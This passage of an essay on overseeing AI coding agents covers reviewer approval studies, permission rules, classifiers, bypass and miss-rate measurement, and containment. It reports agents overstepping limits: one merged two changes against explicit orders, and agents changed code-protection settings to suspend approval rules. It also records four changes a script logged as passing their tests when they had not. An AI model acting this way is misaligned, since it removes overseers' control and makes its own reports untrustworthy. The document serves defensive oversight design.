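The information shown in a request also makes a difference. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them harmful. In one scenario, the user has said that an outside auditor may receive only summary totals, and the agent later asks to send the auditor a file. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name, so a reviewer who sees only the request cannot tell that the file contains the full invoice data. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds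 of prompt.

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's original restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

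Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. Organising the facts around the consequence may have helped further, but after adjustment the difference from the plain log could have been anything from 20 percentage points fewer harmful approvals to 4 points more. In the hardest cases, where the harm depended on a chain of several earlier steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with each format. Reviewers in an office would probably do worse than these volunteers, who had reason to be suspicious because half of all requests were harmful.

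For the dental software company, a useful prompt might read, "You asked for an email to the 12 customers whose bookings moved. This will go to 50,000." It takes longer to prepare and read than "Allow send?", so the company can use prompts like this for only a few decisions.

Reading each of the 7,500 actions that reach developers while prompts are on, at 16 seconds per action, would take them about 33 hours a month. With the loss limit in place, this would reduce the expected loss only from 50 units to 45. If they clicked after two seconds instead, they would spend about four hours and probably catch even less. Forty serious decisions a month, at ten minutes each, would take less than seven hours. The time saved can go to other kinds of oversight. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) identifies three: auditing an agent's work afterwards, monitoring it as it runs, and steering it.

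### Do fewer prompts mean less control?

Someone could object that this design takes decisions away from people. Yan (2026) provides evidence for this objection in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* In the study, 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved every action individually, and another relied on a model to review them. A third group wrote standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something.

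The people who wrote rules saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, but they blocked fewer of the seven improper actions. Their blocking rate was 20 percentage points lower than that of the people who approved everything individually, and 14.5 points lower than the model's.

However, of the 148 improper actions that went ahead in this group, a person had approved 133, and only 15 ran without a prompt under an "allow" rule. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most of the improper actions back to them for a decision. Perhaps people trusted the requests more because they had written the rules, though the study can't confirm that. The results do suggest that cutting prompts helps little unless somebody is prepared to write "never" rules. In the invented company, the manager writes them before any deadline is pressing.

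The study also supports reserving human review for a small number of decisions. People who reviewed every action did slightly better than the automated review, the reverse of Anthropic's result. They had only 18 requests to judge, and more than a third were improper, so they had little time to get bored and good reason to check each one.

The number of prompts is a poor measure of control, because people can stop more harmful attempts while reviewing fewer requests. At Anthropic's catch rate, people answering 7,500 prompts a month would stop about one of the company's ten harmful attempts (10 × 0.75 × 0.136 ≈ 1.0). If they saw only 40 requests, including two of the ten, and approved 24 per cent of harmful ones, as the best-informed volunteers did, they would stop about 1.5. The permissions and the classifier would deal with the other eight attempts.

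The objection is still right that developers lose their say over routine steps to a classifier that another company built and can change. They should at least be able to see what the classifier allowed and blocked, and to stop the agent at any time. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, and recommend letting users reject a whole approach as well as a single action. A developer who refuses one deletion could then tell the agent not to look for another way to delete the same records. The researchers also warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, so a product shouldn't turn a habit of clicking "yes" into a standing permission.

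### Keeping the layers working

The comparison between designs assumed known bypass rates, so the manager has to measure hers. Each month she can calculate the share of sessions in which developers skipped the classifier, and the share of keys that give more access than their task needs. She also needs to know how many approvals came from people, but she can't tell while agents use people's accounts. Manji recommends giving agents separate identities and counting only approvals from accounts that no agent can use.

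Manji shouldn't rely on a tool's own summary, so she went back to the underlying records. For every merge, she checked whether an approval and a passing test had both come first and had both applied to the exact version merged. She found four changes that a script had logged as passing their tests. Three had failed, and for the fourth, no test had started before the merge.

Counting skipped sessions gives the bypass rate but not the miss rate. To measure the miss rate, Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in the agent's output, much as airports test their baggage screeners. Even a reviewer who catches all of ten planted errors could still be missing as many as 26 per cent (with 95 per cent confidence, 1 − 0.05^(1/10)). After 30 without a miss, the upper limit falls to about 10 per cent. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that these tests are also a form of workplace surveillance,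 and staff will adapt to whatever the manager measures. Reviewers judged by time spent, for example, will leave the window open while they do something else. Managers should therefore use the results to change the workload and keep them out of performance reviews.

The manager should also test each layer with the others switched off, on a disposable copy of the system with no real customers and no outside connections. Otherwise a strong layer can hide a broken one. If the agent's account can't delete anything, nobody will discover from daily work that the classifier would have allowed the deletion or that the backup is empty. The manager still needs to test the layers together to find the cases they all miss.

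Many of the failures these tests miss will first appear as near misses, and the manager will hear about them only if people can safely report them. AISI set an example after its July 2026 incident by publishing its own configuration mistakes along with the agents' actions, and by planning an outside review. In a company of eight, it may be enough to write three lines in a shared file saying what the agent tried, what stopped it, and what would have happened otherwise. A developer who reports skipping the classifier to meet a deadline should get help with the deadline.

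If several developers use the same workaround, the manager should treat it as a fault in the design. She might decide in advance that if developers skip a safeguard in more than one session in 20, she will look for the cause before reminding anyone of the rule. If the classifier keeps blocking the nightly tests, for example, she can give those tests their own isolated environment.

Agents' repeated mistakes deserve the same treatment. Over about two and a half weeks, Manji's team wrote 45 standing corrections for its agents. Thirty-five were only instructions, seven had partial technical backing, and just three had a mechanism that enforced them. Before those corrections, an agent with explicit orders to research and take no action had merged two changes. Some corrections are matters of taste that no mechanism could enforce, but when the manager writes the same one twice, she should ask whether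 a permission could enforce it.

Finally, the agent should lose permissions when a layer fails. With the figures above, a successful harmful action causes 100 units of loss instead of 5 when changes can't be undone, so one day without that ability carries as much expected loss as 20 days with it. A small program can test a restore every night and, if the restore fails, make the agent's database account read-only until somebody repairs the backup. The program should first let the agent finish or cancel its current step. It should not wait for the manager's approval, because a busy manager will be tempted to carry on and fix the backup later.

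### Rules that still need strict enforcement

The company can tolerate some workarounds, but it should strictly enforce a ban on disabling containment. Skipping an approval prompt weakens one check that caught little anyway, while disabling containment removes the limit on how much damage other people's mistakes can do. The ban is also easy to audit because every change to the containment settings leaves a record. The company should be just as strict about bans on deleting logs or backups, giving an agent a person's approval account, and concealing an incident.

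Technical enforcement comes before discipline even here. Manji found that agents had issued every change to the code-protection settings recorded in the saved transcripts, including some that suspended the approval rule around individual merges during an emergency. They could do this because the account they used had permission to change the settings. The remedy is to withhold that permission from any account an agent can use. As AISI puts it, good containment "should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries".

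People will sometimes have a legitimate reason to lift a limit, for example to move all 50,000 records to a new system over a weekend. If the company has no official way to do that, somebody will bypass the limit. So two people should be able to lift a named limit together, for a stated reason and a fixed number of hours, after which it automatically takes effect again. The manager also needs a second person's signature, because she is the only one who could otherwise remove every layer alone.
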